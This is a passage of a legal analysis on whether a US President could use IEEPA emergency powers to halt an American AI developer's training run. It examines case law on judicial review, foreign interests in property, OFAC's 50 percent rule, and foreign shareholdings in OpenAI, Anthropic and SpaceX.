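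The Court's ruling on the American lawsuits helps the President even less. The Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorise him to suspend Americans' claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims with foreign governments. There is no comparable history of presidents bargaining away American companies' freedom to do research. *Dames & Moore* therefore supports using IEEPA to carry out an international agreement, but gives little support for including a domestic halt in one.

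If the President declared a single threat covering AI development at home and abroad, the halt would deal directly with the American part, but the declaration would be vulnerable to challenge under the foreign-source requirement. The more completely a danger lies abroad, the more easily it meets that requirement, but the less an American halt does about it. Foreign theft of American models largely avoids this tradeoff, because the thieves are abroad and the models are in the United States.

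### How closely judges would look

In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1986), one of the cases behind judges' usual deference to emergency declarations, a federal district court declined to decide whether Nicaragua was enough of a threat to justify President Reagan's embargo. WilmerHale quotes the court as saying it could not decide without "making its own policy judgments about national security and foreign policy". Another district court took the same approach to the emergency over foreigners' access to American goods and technology. That ruling would help a President who declared an emergency over foreigners' access to American AI.

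In the 2025 tariff litigation, the government claimed that courts could not review the President's declaration of an emergency. It could rely on Supreme Court precedent that judges do not review how the President uses discretion that a statute gives him. But the *Yoshida* court said that, although judges would normally leave the declaration alone, they would "not hesitate to review the actions taken in response". The trade court in the 2025 litigation also rejected the argument that the "deal with" requirement was a political question outside its competence.

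Arguing that courts cannot review IEEPA's conditions would also create a constitutional problem for the government. Congress may delegate power to the President only if it sets boundaries that courts and the public can use to tell whether he has obeyed the law. Appeals courts have upheld IEEPA against claims that it lacks such boundaries, including in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). In the tariff case, the government cited the foreign-source requirement and the words "unusual and extraordinary" as boundaries, but they are much less convincing as boundaries if no court may enforce them.

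Taranto recognised this even though he would have allowed the tariffs. He thought the declaration of a national emergency was probably unreviewable, because the National Emergencies Act sets no standard for one, but he was unwilling to say the same of IEEPA's requirement that the threat be unusual and extraordinary. He would still have had judges defer heavily to the President's predictions and policy judgments. Under that approach, a court would be unlikely to reject a President's estimate of how dangerous a model might be, but it could reject a finding that did not fit the statute.

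The importers argued that trade deficits were too old to be unusual. Taranto replied that they had ignored the President's findings, including a rise of more than 40% in the goods deficit over five years and damage to American manufacturing. A developer challenging a halt would likewise have to answer the President's findings about AI, and a general argument that technology has always been risky would not be enough. On appeal, the challengers did not dispute that the tariff emergencies had a foreign source, so the litigation left that requirement largely untested.

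The case for close review is stronger when the facts are new and mostly domestic. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, proposes that courts defer most when the government is trying to stop an adversary from gaining an advantage, because the evidence may be secret and the President is acting within his core foreign affairs role. Evans would have them defer much less on measures meant to strengthen domestic industry, because these resemble ordinary economic regulation and usually rest on public information.

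A halt to prevent theft by a foreign intelligence service belongs in the first group. A halt over loss of control fits neither group well, but Evans's reasons for deference are weaker there because much of the evidence would be in the developer's own test results and the President would be regulating safety at home. This is a scholar's proposal that no judge has to follow, but it suggests that the words "national security" in an order's title should not determine how closely a court examines it.

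Developers could also challenge OFAC, the agency enforcing the halt, under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions but does not apply to the President. WilmerHale notes that a court may overturn a designation that has no rational link to the declared emergency, or one that treats similar organisations differently without a good reason. If OFAC stopped the example developer but not a rival with a similar model, it would have to explain why. It could reply that IEEPA covered only the company with foreign ties. That would explain the difference legally, but it would also show how poorly the order matched the danger. A President could reduce the risk of such a challenge by writing the whole rule himself and leaving OFAC little to decide.

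### Whether a ruling would come in time

A developer could have the better legal argument and still be subject to a halt for its full six months. The first suit in the tariff case began on 14 April 2025, and the trade court ruled about six weeks later, but the Federal Circuit let the tariffs continue during the appeal. The Supreme Court decided the case more than ten months after the suit began, by which time a six-month halt would have ended.

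The important decision would therefore be whether a judge suspended the halt at the start of the case. The judge would consider who was likely to win, whether the developer would suffer harm that money could not repair, the balance of hardships and the public interest. The developer could argue that six months lost in a fast-moving industry, unlike a tariff, cannot be refunded. The government would answer that a stolen or uncontrollable model might do permanent damage. If the government had classified evidence of a specific threat, many judges would hesitate to let training resume before they had studied that evidence.

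A developer that wins in court might also get relief only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case. The Federal Circuit cited that ruling when it set aside the trade court's nationwide injunction against the tariffs and told that court to reconsider. Other developers might have to bring their own suits or persuade the government to treat the first ruling as binding for everyone.

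### Why Congress would need the President or two-thirds

Congress could end the emergency without waiting for a court, but only by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Until 1985, Congress could use a resolution that never went to the President. It gave up that method because the Supreme Court had held in *Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties that way.

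Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes, the President who ordered the halt could keep the emergency in force with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

The National Emergencies Act is meant to force a quick vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full chamber is then supposed to vote within three. In March 2025 the House of Representatives avoided these deadlines for the drug emergencies declared that February by adopting a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days. The Senate voted on 2 April 2025 to end the emergency concerning Canada, but under that rule individual members could not force the House to vote. Later that month, a resolution to end the emergency behind Trump's wider tariffs failed on a tied Senate vote.

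## What counts as a foreign interest in property

Even after declaring an emergency over a sufficiently foreign threat, a President can control only what IEEPA covers. To halt training, he would have to rely on the property power in section 1702(a)(1)(B). The codified text has five parts, and an order must satisfy all of them.

| Part | Wording | How the example order fits |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "prohibit", "prevent", "regulate" and others | It prohibits training |
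| Dealing | "use", "holding", "transfer" and others | Training uses chips and buildings |
| Property | "any property" | Chips, buildings and contracts are property |
| Foreign interest | "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" | It depends on who has a claim to each item |
| Jurisdiction | The person or the property is under American jurisdiction | The company and its machines are in the United States |

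A ban on training would easily satisfy IEEPA's requirements for the type of government action and the type of dealing in property. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court declined to read a power to tax into the word "regulate", but a ban needs no implied power because the statute expressly lists "prohibit". A company that runs its chips for four months is plainly using them. The President could also forbid training while allowing other uses, so the developer might keep serving customers with its existing models on the same machines.

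The difficulty lies in the foreign interest, because IEEPA contains no general power to stop a company from doing something dangerous.

### Whether the closing words remove the requirement

The property power ends with the words "with respect to any property, subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A government lawyer might argue that these words create a separate power over all property in the country, whether or not a foreigner has an interest in it. If a court agreed, the example order would cover every developer, and most of the objections to it under section 1702 would no longer apply.

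The grammar is against this reading. The phrase "with respect to any property" follows "by any person, or", and both phrases describe the dealings listed earlier in the sentence. Together they require either the person or the property to be under American jurisdiction. The President could therefore reach a French company's shipment of Iranian gold through New York, because the gold is under American jurisdiction, and an American bank's shipment of it through Paris, because the bank is. If "with respect to any property" granted a separate power, the verb "prohibit" would also have no object, leaving unstated what the President could prohibit.

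The statutory history supports the same reading. In section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, as the U.S. Code prints it, the same words appear separately after the payments and property clauses, as a condition on both. When Congress added the confiscation power to IEEPA in 2001, it moved the words into the two older powers. The amendment notes, reprinted by the customs reference site CustomsMobile, record this as a substitution at the end of the property power. Congress would hardly have used such a change to give the President control of all American property.

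The payments power provides the best answer. In Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*, the same closing words also follow the rule that the President may control bank transfers only if they involve a foreign interest. If the words cancelled the foreign-interest requirement for property, they would cancel it for bank transfers too, undoing a limit Congress added in 1977.

Judges have also treated the foreign-interest requirement as a real constraint. In the leading cases, they examined at length whether a foreigner had an interest in money that was already in the United States, which would have been unnecessary if the money's location alone had satisfied the requirement.

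### OFAC's definitions and the end of deference

OFAC defines "property" with a list of dozens of items, which Judge Willett reproduced in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The list includes money, ships, leaseholds, liens, patents, copyrights, services and contracts "of any nature whatsoever". OFAC defines an "interest" in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and the interest may be "present, future, or contingent".

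The second formula predates IEEPA. Executive Order 8389, which President Roosevelt signed in 1940 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, used it for property linked to designated foreign countries, in the text CustomsMobile reprints. The government could argue that Congress knew how officials had read "any interest" when it chose to keep the phrase in 1977.

The government could also rely on section 1704, which lets the President issue the regulations he needs to exercise IEEPA's powers, "including regulations prescribing definitions". Judge Sentelle relied on it in *Consarc Corporation v. Iraqi Ministry* (1994). Consarc, a New Jersey manufacturer, had agreed to sell furnaces to Iraq, and an Iraqi bank had pledged $6.4 million in a New York account to secure payment. The American government revoked the export licences after learning that Iraq wanted the furnaces for its nuclear weapons programme.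 Iraq then invaded Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush froze Iraqi property.

Consarc claimed the $6.4 million. The court held that the money was still frozen Iraqi property because, on the day of the freeze, Iraq was due to get it back if Consarc did not ship the furnaces. That possibility was a "contingent" interest under OFAC's definition. Sentelle accepted the definition under *Chevron* (1984), a Supreme Court decision that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

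The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Court recognised that some statutes expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and section 1704 may be one. Even then, judges must decide how far that authority extends. Willett noted this exception but did not decide whether it covered OFAC's definitions, because the government lost even under them.

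A developer has a good argument that section 1704 cannot widen the property power. The section allows definitions necessary for exercising the authorities IEEPA grants, and IEEPA grants no authority over property in which no foreigner has an interest. OFAC can fill in the details of "interest", but it cannot define the word so loosely that everything qualifies. Congress was trying to stop emergency powers from growing as they had when Roosevelt redefined "banking institutions" to reach consumer credit.

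*Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*, so the government can still cite those that approved OFAC's definitions. But those cases involved Iraqi bank deposits and the funds of charities with alleged terrorist ties, so they would bind a judge less in a case applying the same definitions to an American company's data centre.

### American owners and foreign beneficiaries

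Global Relief Foundation was an Illinois charity that operated in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The Treasury froze all its assets on 14 December 2001 while investigating whether it supported terrorism. The charity argued that an American corporation is an American citizen and owns its own property, so no foreigner could have an interest in its bank accounts.

In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. Paul H. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Easterbrook agreed that the charity was American even though two of its three directors were foreign nationals, because neither directors nor shareholders change a corporation's citizenship. He still rejected its argument, because a foreigner can have a beneficial interest in property that an American legally owns. He gave the hypothetical example of Osama bin Laden putting money into an Illinois trust to buy weapons for al-Qaida. An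 American bank would legally own the money, but al-Qaida would benefit from it.

Easterbrook therefore looked at who could control the assets and how they could be used. Global Relief spent its money abroad for the benefit of people who were not American citizens, so IEEPA could cover its assets. He added that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze, and he left the evidence about terrorism to the trial court. Judge Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an "interest" might sometimes be tenuous and would need care.

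The example developer's Delaware charter would therefore not be enough to protect it. But Easterbrook's approach helps a company that controls its own machines and trains a model for its own business. He distinguished the charity's funds from Americans' legal claims against Iran, which were meant to produce money for use in the United States. A developer could argue that its data centre serves a similar purpose, although it would have to separately address the benefit that foreign shareholders and customers receive.

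In December 2001, OFAC designated another charity, the Texas-based Holy Land Foundation, for its links to Hamas, the Palestinian organisation that the government had already listed as terrorist. In *Holy Land*, the charity made the narrower argument that IEEPA allowed a freeze of its property only if Hamas had a legally enforceable interest in it.

Judge Sentelle rejected this argument in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. John D. Ashcroft* (2003). He reasoned that Congress wrote "any interest" and did not limit it to interests that a court would enforce. He endorsed Easterbrook's reasoning and found ample evidence that the charity raised money for Hamas and that Hamas officials had given it funds. He also cited deference to OFAC, but he relied first on the statute's text, so his reading of "any interest" would probably survive *Loper Bright*.

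In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, the charity asked the Supreme Court to review the question, which the Department of Justice set out in its brief. The Court declined to hear the case. The broad reading therefore comes from appeals courts, in cases where money moved between an American charity and people abroad.

### When the claimed interest fails

The government lost in *Centrifugal Casting*, which also arose from the freeze on Iraq. Centrifugal Casting, an American company, had agreed to supply an Iraqi state agency with $27.4 million of equipment for making iron pipe. It received a 10% down payment through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that does not depend on disputes about the underlying sale. The government argued that Iraq had an interest in this $2.7 million because the company had not performed the contract and Iraq was entitled to its money back.

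Judge Seymour disagreed in *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co., Inc. v. American Bank & Trust Co* (1992). A bank had paid the company, and the evidence did not show that Iraq had repaid the bank. Even if the company had broken the contract, Seymour knew of no authority holding that a possible claim gives the claimant a property interest in the other side's assets before anyone has sued. She accepted that courts should construe Iraqi interests broadly, but would not create an interest that ordinary law did not recognise.

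*Centrifugal Casting* concerned only the orders and regulations on Iraq, which covered Iraqi "property or interests in property". It is also in tension with *Holy Land*, because Judge Seymour looked for a "legally cognizable" interest and Judge Sentelle did not require a legally protected one. The results are easier to reconcile, because Hamas was exchanging money with the charity, whereas Iraq had at most a grievance against its supplier. A developer could cite *Centrifugal Casting* to argue that a foreigner does not have an interest in its computers just because the foreigner might one day sue it.

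The government did better when Consarc's dispute returned to court. In Sentelle's second opinion, *Consarc Corp. v. U.S. Treasury Dep't, Office of Foreign Assets Control* (1995), the court accepted that Iraq no longer had an interest in its down payment on the furnaces, but found that it still had "some interest" in the furnaces Consarc had made for it, even though title had never passed. OFAC could refuse to release the furnaces until Consarc put the down payment into a blocked account.

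That ruling suggests an indirect way to halt training. OFAC could block equipment in which a foreigner has an interest, and offer to release it if the developer stops training on its other machines. The developer could reply that Consarc's furnaces and down payment were part of the same sale to Iraq, while the developer's machines might be unrelated to each other. The court also deferred to OFAC under *Chevron*, which the government can no longer rely on.

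### Software that nobody could own

The dispute in *Van Loon* was over the word "property". Tornado Cash was software that pooled cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders could not easily match deposits with withdrawals. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and OFAC designated it in 2022. Parts of Tornado Cash were "immutable smart contracts", which are programs on a public network that run automatically and nobody can change or remove. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently ended anyone's control over them.

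Six users sued. Writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Willett held that property must be capable of being owned. He found that nobody could own these programs because nobody could control them or exclude others from using them. The government relied on OFAC's list, but Willett found that everything on it could be owned. He also found that the programs were not contracts, because there was no second party to agree to them, and not services, because they were tools that people used to perform a service.

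The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash had an "interest" in the programs, so the case offers little guidance on how strong a foreign interest must be. It does show that judges will enforce the property power's limits even when they accept the security concern as legitimate.

A developer that does not release its model for download would gain little from the ruling, because it can still alter the model, delete it or refuse access. The owners of Tornado Cash had given up those powers. A model that anyone can download is more like Tornado Cash, because its developer cannot recall the copies. But each person who holds a copy can still delete it or keep others from using it, so Willett's reasoning might not apply to such models.

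The distinction between tools and services may help the developer more. A company that trains a model for itself is using its own tools and is not performing a service for anyone else, even though the government might call the training run a "service" so that it would not have to identify any particular machine.

### The things a training run uses

Suppose the example developer is training in its own data centre. The government could look for a foreign interest in each thing the training run needs.

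The company has paid the foreign manufacturer for its chips, but a foreign bank that financed the purchase and held a lien on the chips would have an interest in them, because it could seize them if the company defaulted. A foreign landlord or mortgage lender would likewise have an interest in the building. These are ordinary legal interests, and the government would have a strong case for prohibiting the use of that property. The company could remove the foreign interest by repaying the loan or buying the building.

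The developer's electricity supply contract is property under OFAC's definition. If the utility is American, both parties are American, and no foreign country or national has a direct claim under the contract. Foreign shareholders in the utility would raise the same issue as foreign shareholders in the developer.

**Data.** Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, including many works whose copyrights belong to foreigners. OFAC lists copyrights as property, so the government could argue that training "uses" property in which foreign nationals have an interest. This argument is unusually useful because it could cover developers with no foreign investors, lenders or customers.

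But a French novelist whose book is in the collection does not control the developer's chips or own a share of its model. The copyright in the book is also different property from the copy on the developer's disk. *Centrifugal Casting* suggests that an infringement claim she has not brought gives her no interest in the developer's other assets. At most, the government could prohibit training on foreign works, and the developer could try to remove them. Removing them would be slow and might weaken the model, but the developer could still train on the remaining works. The exemption for informational materials is a further obstacle.

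A Canadian engineer at the company has an interest in his employment contract, and OFAC counts both services and contracts as property. The government could therefore argue that IEEPA lets it stop him from working on the training run. But his contract would not by itself give him an interest in the machines his colleagues operate. If it did, hiring one foreigner would bring an American employer's whole business within the President's emergency powers.

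**Model weights.** A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can control and sell them like other property. A foreign company might have an interest in an unfinished model if the company had commissioned the model or bought rights to it in advance. *Consarc* would support that claim, since Iraq had an interest in furnaces it had ordered but never owned.

A foreign spy who hopes to steal the weights has no such claim. This is a serious problem for the government because foreign theft is one of the easiest threats to fit within section 1701. The government could cite Easterbrook's statement that IEEPA is meant to control assets that enemy aliens could use, but he was explaining why the foreign beneficiaries of an American charity mattered, and that charity, Global Relief, was already spending its money for them. Planning to steal property does not make a thief its beneficiary. If it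 did, the President could control any property in the United States that a foreigner hoped to steal.

The government would probably find a foreign interest in at least one of the many things a large training run needs. It would then have to explain why an interest in one item allows it to stop the use of all the others. The cases that read "interest" broadly involved charities whose funds went abroad, so the judges did not have to decide whether a foreign lien on one rack of chips would allow the government to stop the use of the rest of a data centre.

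### Designating an American developer

If the government designated a developer, it would not have to examine each machine separately, because designation blocks all of a company's property. Without a licence from OFAC, the developer could not buy electricity, pay its engineers or serve its customers. This would stop training, but it would be far harsher than the example order, which does not restrict the rest of the business.

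*Global Relief* and *Holy Land* show that OFAC can designate an American organisation. To do so, OFAC needs an executive order that sets out who qualifies. The 2001 terrorism order, as Sentelle described it, covered anyone "owned or controlled by" a listed terrorist or acting "for or on behalf of" one. It also covered people who gave support to listed terrorists. The current cyber order allows only foreign targets, so the President would have to amend it or sign a new one to cover American organisations.

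The President could write the new order to cover any company that trains a dangerous model. But section 1702 would still require a foreign interest in the property that OFAC blocks, and an American company does not give a foreigner such an interest merely by building a dangerous model. In *Holy Land*, the evidence of Hamas's interest met this requirement. The government would need similar evidence tying the AI developer's property to a foreign country or national.

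The evidence in *Holy Land* went well beyond a few foreign contacts. The trial court found that the charity had had financial connections with Hamas since its creation in 1989, that its leaders had met with Hamas leaders, and that it had paid charities Hamas controlled. The court also found that the charity supported the families of Hamas "martyrs" and prisoners, and that its Jerusalem office had acted on behalf of Hamas. Informants had told the FBI that the charity funded Hamas.

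The legal standard still favoured the government. OFAC could rely on hearsay and intelligence reports, and the judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported its decision. They also let OFAC use classified evidence that the charity never saw.

An AI developer might meet this test if a foreign intelligence service secretly financed it and chose which models it trained, or if it was building a model to hand over to a hostile army. The foreign government would then control or benefit from the company's assets, as Easterbrook's approach requires. Evidence that the model might escape human control would not help establish a foreign interest.

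Ordinary foreign business would be a much weaker basis. Suppose the developer knowingly sold access to its models to a hacking group that OFAC had designated. The developer might be breaking the sanctions, and the sale might count as "technological support" under an order like the one on terrorism. The group would have an interest in its own account and any money it had paid in advance, but it is hard to see how this would give it an interest in every chip the developer owns. A court could distinguish the charities because raising money for use abroad was central to their work.

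A designation would also invite constitutional challenges over notice and the seizure of property. In one case that WilmerHale describes, a court held that OFAC's freeze on an Ohio charity's property during an investigation was a seizure.

Such a provisional freeze may be the government's fastest option. Since 2001, IEEPA has let the President block property "during the pendency of an investigation", before OFAC decides whether to designate the owner. The Treasury froze Global Relief's assets in December 2001 and designated the organization about ten months later, on 18 October 2002. A freeze that long would outlast the example order.

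The investigative power covers the same property as the rest of the clause, so OFAC would still need grounds to think that a foreigner had an interest in the developer's assets. A report that a foreign government was secretly directing the company could provide those grounds, even if the report later proved wrong. To stop every developer this way, OFAC would need separate grounds for each one.

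## Foreign investors in American AI companies

Most large AI developers have foreign shareholders, because training is expensive and some of the money has come from sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and foreign technology companies. The question for the example order is whether owning part of a company gives a foreigner an interest in the machines the company uses for training.

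### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The largest disclosed foreign stake belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. It held 11% of OpenAI in December 2025, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank returns to profit in Q3 as OpenAI bet drives valuation boost*. SoftBank then invested another $30 billion in three instalments, the last in October 2026. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports that this brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took part in OpenAI's 2024 funding round and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan, but the size of its stake is not public.

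Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI may follow in 2027.

Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders are American. Amazon was due to hold about 14.7% after the listing and Alphabet, Google's parent, about 13.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that these are the only significant shareholders Anthropic disclosed, because it did not individually name investors with less than 5%. The known foreign investors are all in that smaller group:

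- **GIC**, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion.
- **The Qatar Investment Authority** confirmed that it joined a $13 billion funding round but did not disclose its share, according to Maceda, in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*.
- **TSMC**, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, was one of seven companies that together bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.
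- **Samsung and SK hynix**, South Korean memory-chip makers, took part in a round in May 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by a marketplace for private shares and so a weaker source.

The size of the rounds sets a rough upper limit on some of these stakes. Qatar joined a $13 billion round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so all the investors in that round together bought about 7% of the company. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported more than a dozen investors in the round, and later rounds diluted their holdings. The $26 billion that TSMC and the six American companies paid bought a little over 2%.

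xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, as Arab News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) reported. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the only holders above 5% of any class of voting shares are Musk and a group of funds run by the Chicago firm Valor. xAI had named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority as investors in its December 2024 funding round. If they kept their shares through the merger, they now own small parts of SpaceX.

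None of the known foreign investors in Anthropic or SpaceX could direct either company by voting. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Musk expected to have 84.4% of the votes at SpaceX after its offering.

### What a shareholder owns

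A foreign fund's property includes its shares in an American AI company, the dividends due on them and the right to vote them. IEEPA plainly covers all of these. The chips, the model's weights and the electricity contract belong to the company, which the law treats as a separate person from its shareholders.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Farm workers from Latin America had sued Dole and other companies over injuries from a pesticide, and Dole had brought two Israeli chemical companies into the case. To be treated as agencies of a foreign state under American law, as they wanted, the Israeli companies had to show that Israel owned a majority of their shares. But Israel had held its stake through other companies, which owned the shares.

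Justice Kennedy held that this was not enough. Owning a subsidiary's shares does not by itself make a parent company the owner of the subsidiary's assets, so Israel did not own the shares that its companies held. Israel's degree of control did not matter because the statute required ownership. Kennedy added that Congress knows how to cover indirect ownership when it wants to, since other statutes mention it expressly.

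*Dole* helps a developer because SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI is a much weaker link than the ones the Court found insufficient there. Kennedy's last point also helps, because the words "direct or indirect" come from OFAC's definition of an interest and do not appear in IEEPA's property power.

But *Dole* was about the word "owned", and IEEPA requires only "any interest". Someone can have an interest in a thing without owning it, as a tenant or a mortgage lender does. The appeals courts in the charity cases also read "any interest" to include benefits that no court would enforce. A government lawyer would argue that SoftBank has a very large financial interest in what OpenAI's chips produce, no matter who owns the chips.

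An older Supreme Court decision, *Kaufman v. Société Internationale* (1952), also supports the government's side. A Swiss holding company was trying to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the statute from which IEEPA descends. The Court let some of the company's American shareholders join the case and held that innocent shareholders had an interest in the seized assets in proportion to their shares.

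A developer could answer that the Court in *Kaufman* recognized shareholders' interest in corporate property to protect innocent investors from confiscation. That does not mean that any foreign shareholding, however small, lets the President control an American company. But after *Kaufman*, the developer cannot claim that shareholders never have such an interest.

The government could also try to classify the developer itself as foreign. President Roosevelt's 1940 freezing order treated a company as a national of a foreign country if that country or its nationals owned "a substantial part" of its stock. If a President adopted that definition under IEEPA, he might classify the example developer as a Japanese national, and a foreign national would then have an interest in everything the developer owned. Easterbrook's opinion in *Global Relief* is a serious obstacle, because he held that foreign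 shareholders do not change an American corporation's citizenship. The President may define IEEPA's terms, but it would be hard to defend a definition that treated a Delaware company as Japanese because of a 12% shareholder as the best reading of "national".

### The 50 percent rule

If people whose property OFAC has blocked together own 50% or more of a company, OFAC treats the company as blocked too, even if it has never named the company. OFAC's 2014 guidance explains that the blocked owners "are considered to have an interest in all property" of such a company, and "interest" is the central word in section 1702.

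OFAC adds together the stakes of all sanctioned investors, so three with 20%, 20% and 10% would make a company blocked, although none has a majority. OFAC counts a stake held through another company only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. Suppose a sanctioned fund owned 8% of the example developer directly and half of an American holding company that owned another 42%. OFAC would count the full 42%, for a total of 50%, and treat the developer as blocked. If the fund owned only 49% of the holding company, OFAC would count just the 8%.

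OFAC warns people to be careful with companies in which blocked persons own a large stake of less than 50%, but it does not treat those companies as blocked. An American bank may generally do business with a company that is 30% owned by a sanctioned person, as long as that person is not involved in the dealing.

This gives a developer a strong argument, because OFAC, the agency that administers IEEPA, does not assume that a minority shareholder, even a sanctioned one, has an interest in everything the company owns. SoftBank, GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority are from friendly countries, and OFAC has not sanctioned them. Even if the President blocked both foreign shareholders of the example developer, their combined 20% stake would be well below the 50% threshold.

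The rule does not settle the question. OFAC wrote it so that banks and traders could tell which companies to avoid. A government lawyer would argue that it sets the threshold at which blocking becomes automatic, and that the statute also allows blocking below that threshold. OFAC could also lower the threshold. A developer would reply that courts should give little weight to a change of position made just in time for a halt.

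For stakes of 50% or more, the rule also works against developers. *Dole* implies that even a sole shareholder does not own the company's assets, but OFAC treats the owner of a 50% stake as having an interest in all of them. Any developer with a foreign majority owner would therefore be in a much weaker position than the three companies described above.

### The example developer's 8% and 12%

Suppose the developer has a billion shares worth $400 each, which makes the company worth $400 billion, and it decides to pay a dividend of $1 billion.

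| Holder | Shares | Value | Part of the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund (8%) | 80 million | $32 billion | $80 million |
| Japanese company (12%) | 120 million | $48 billion | $120 million |
| American holders (80%) | 800 million | $320 billion | $800 million |

An order could block the two foreign holdings, provided it dealt with a declared foreign threat. The Gulf fund and the Japanese company would still own $80 billion of shares, but they could not sell or vote them without a licence. Their $200 million of dividends would go into blocked accounts. The order would not affect the training run, because the developer would still have its chips, engineers and electricity.

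Blocking foreign investors' votes would mostly strengthen the American holders. A founder with 45% of the shares needs allies to win a shareholder vote. If the foreign-held 20% were not counted, that founder would hold 45 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or about 56%, and could win alone.

IEEPA lets the President "direct and compel" the exercise of rights over foreign property, so he could order the two investors to vote to stop the training run. But together they hold only a fifth of the votes. Under Delaware law, a company's board manages its business and shareholders influence the board mainly by electing its members, so even a majority of shareholder votes would probably have to be used to replace the directors before the run could be stopped.

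An order would work better against new investment than against money already invested. If the Gulf fund had promised $10 billion for the next training run, the order could stop the payment because the money would still belong to the fund. A similar order in September 2026 could have kept SoftBank's last $10 billion from reaching OpenAI. Losing a payment might delay a developer that was short of cash, but a developer with enough cash could continue without it. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month, more than SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to date.

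Restricting investment is also closer to what Congress intended. In May 2018 the Trump administration said it would use executive powers to keep Chinese buyers out of advanced technology, then decided to rely on the committee that reviews foreign acquisitions case by case. Such restrictions keep foreign money out of American companies, whereas a halt based on foreign shareholdings would depend on foreigners remaining shareholders.

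The example developer could therefore try to remove its foreign investors. Buying their two holdings would cost $80 billion at the current price, or $88 billion if the sellers insisted on a 10% premium. That could use up the money for several training runs. Finding American investors to buy the shares would be cheaper for the developer, because they would pay the sellers directly. If the foreign investors refused to sell, American shareholders could approve a merger that paid the foreign minority in cash, although a court might have to decide the fair price.

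A President who expected a sale could freeze the shares first, because IEEPA clearly covers transfers of foreign-owned shares. The two investors would then have to remain shareholders, and the government could cite their stake as its reason for controlling the company. A judge might well suspect that the President froze the shares only to preserve that reason.

Anthropic and SpaceX could not use a buyout to end foreign ownership, because anyone with a brokerage account in London or Singapore can buy a listed company's shares. A foreigner who sells can also buy again the next day. Most of Anthropic's earlier investors agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, so a fund such as GIC might need permission to sell before May 2027.

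### If any foreign shareholder were enough

Under the broadest reading of "any interest", a single foreign-owned share would bring everything a company owns within the President's power. The example order could then cover OpenAI, because the Japanese company SoftBank is an investor, and Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, because foreigners can buy their publicly traded shares. Few large developers could therefore keep training while their rivals stopped.

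If any foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would also cover nearly every other listed company in the United States. Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone owns shares in more than a thousand of them. During a properly declared emergency, the President could forbid a carmaker to run its assembly line or a supermarket chain to open its stores because the fund owned 1% of each company. Only companies owned entirely by Americans, such as family farms and local builders, would be outside his reach.

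IEEPA might cover even some of these cases if interests pass through several companies. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so Alphabet's foreign shareholders would then have an interest in Anthropic's chips even if they owned no Anthropic shares. Index funds, which buy the shares in a market index, add another layer, because some of their investors live abroad. The research firm Intropic, quoted by Khaleej Times, expects that by the end of 2026 such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

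The power under IEEPA would widen further if dual citizens counted as foreign nationals. Musk, SpaceX's controlling shareholder, was born in South Africa and became a Canadian citizen before he became an American one. If he has kept either earlier citizenship, a judge who read the statute literally enough could call him a foreign national.

The government's best reply is that the foreign-interest requirement is not the only limit on the President. He must also find an unusual threat with a foreign source and use his powers only to deal with it, so he could not close supermarkets for no reason. That is true, but Congress imposed the foreign-interest requirement in addition to those conditions. If it excluded only businesses with no foreign money anywhere in their ownership, it would no longer separate international dealings from domestic ones, which was the committee's purpose in 1977. A court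 would also expect clearer language from Congress before concluding that the President had power over almost the whole corporate economy.

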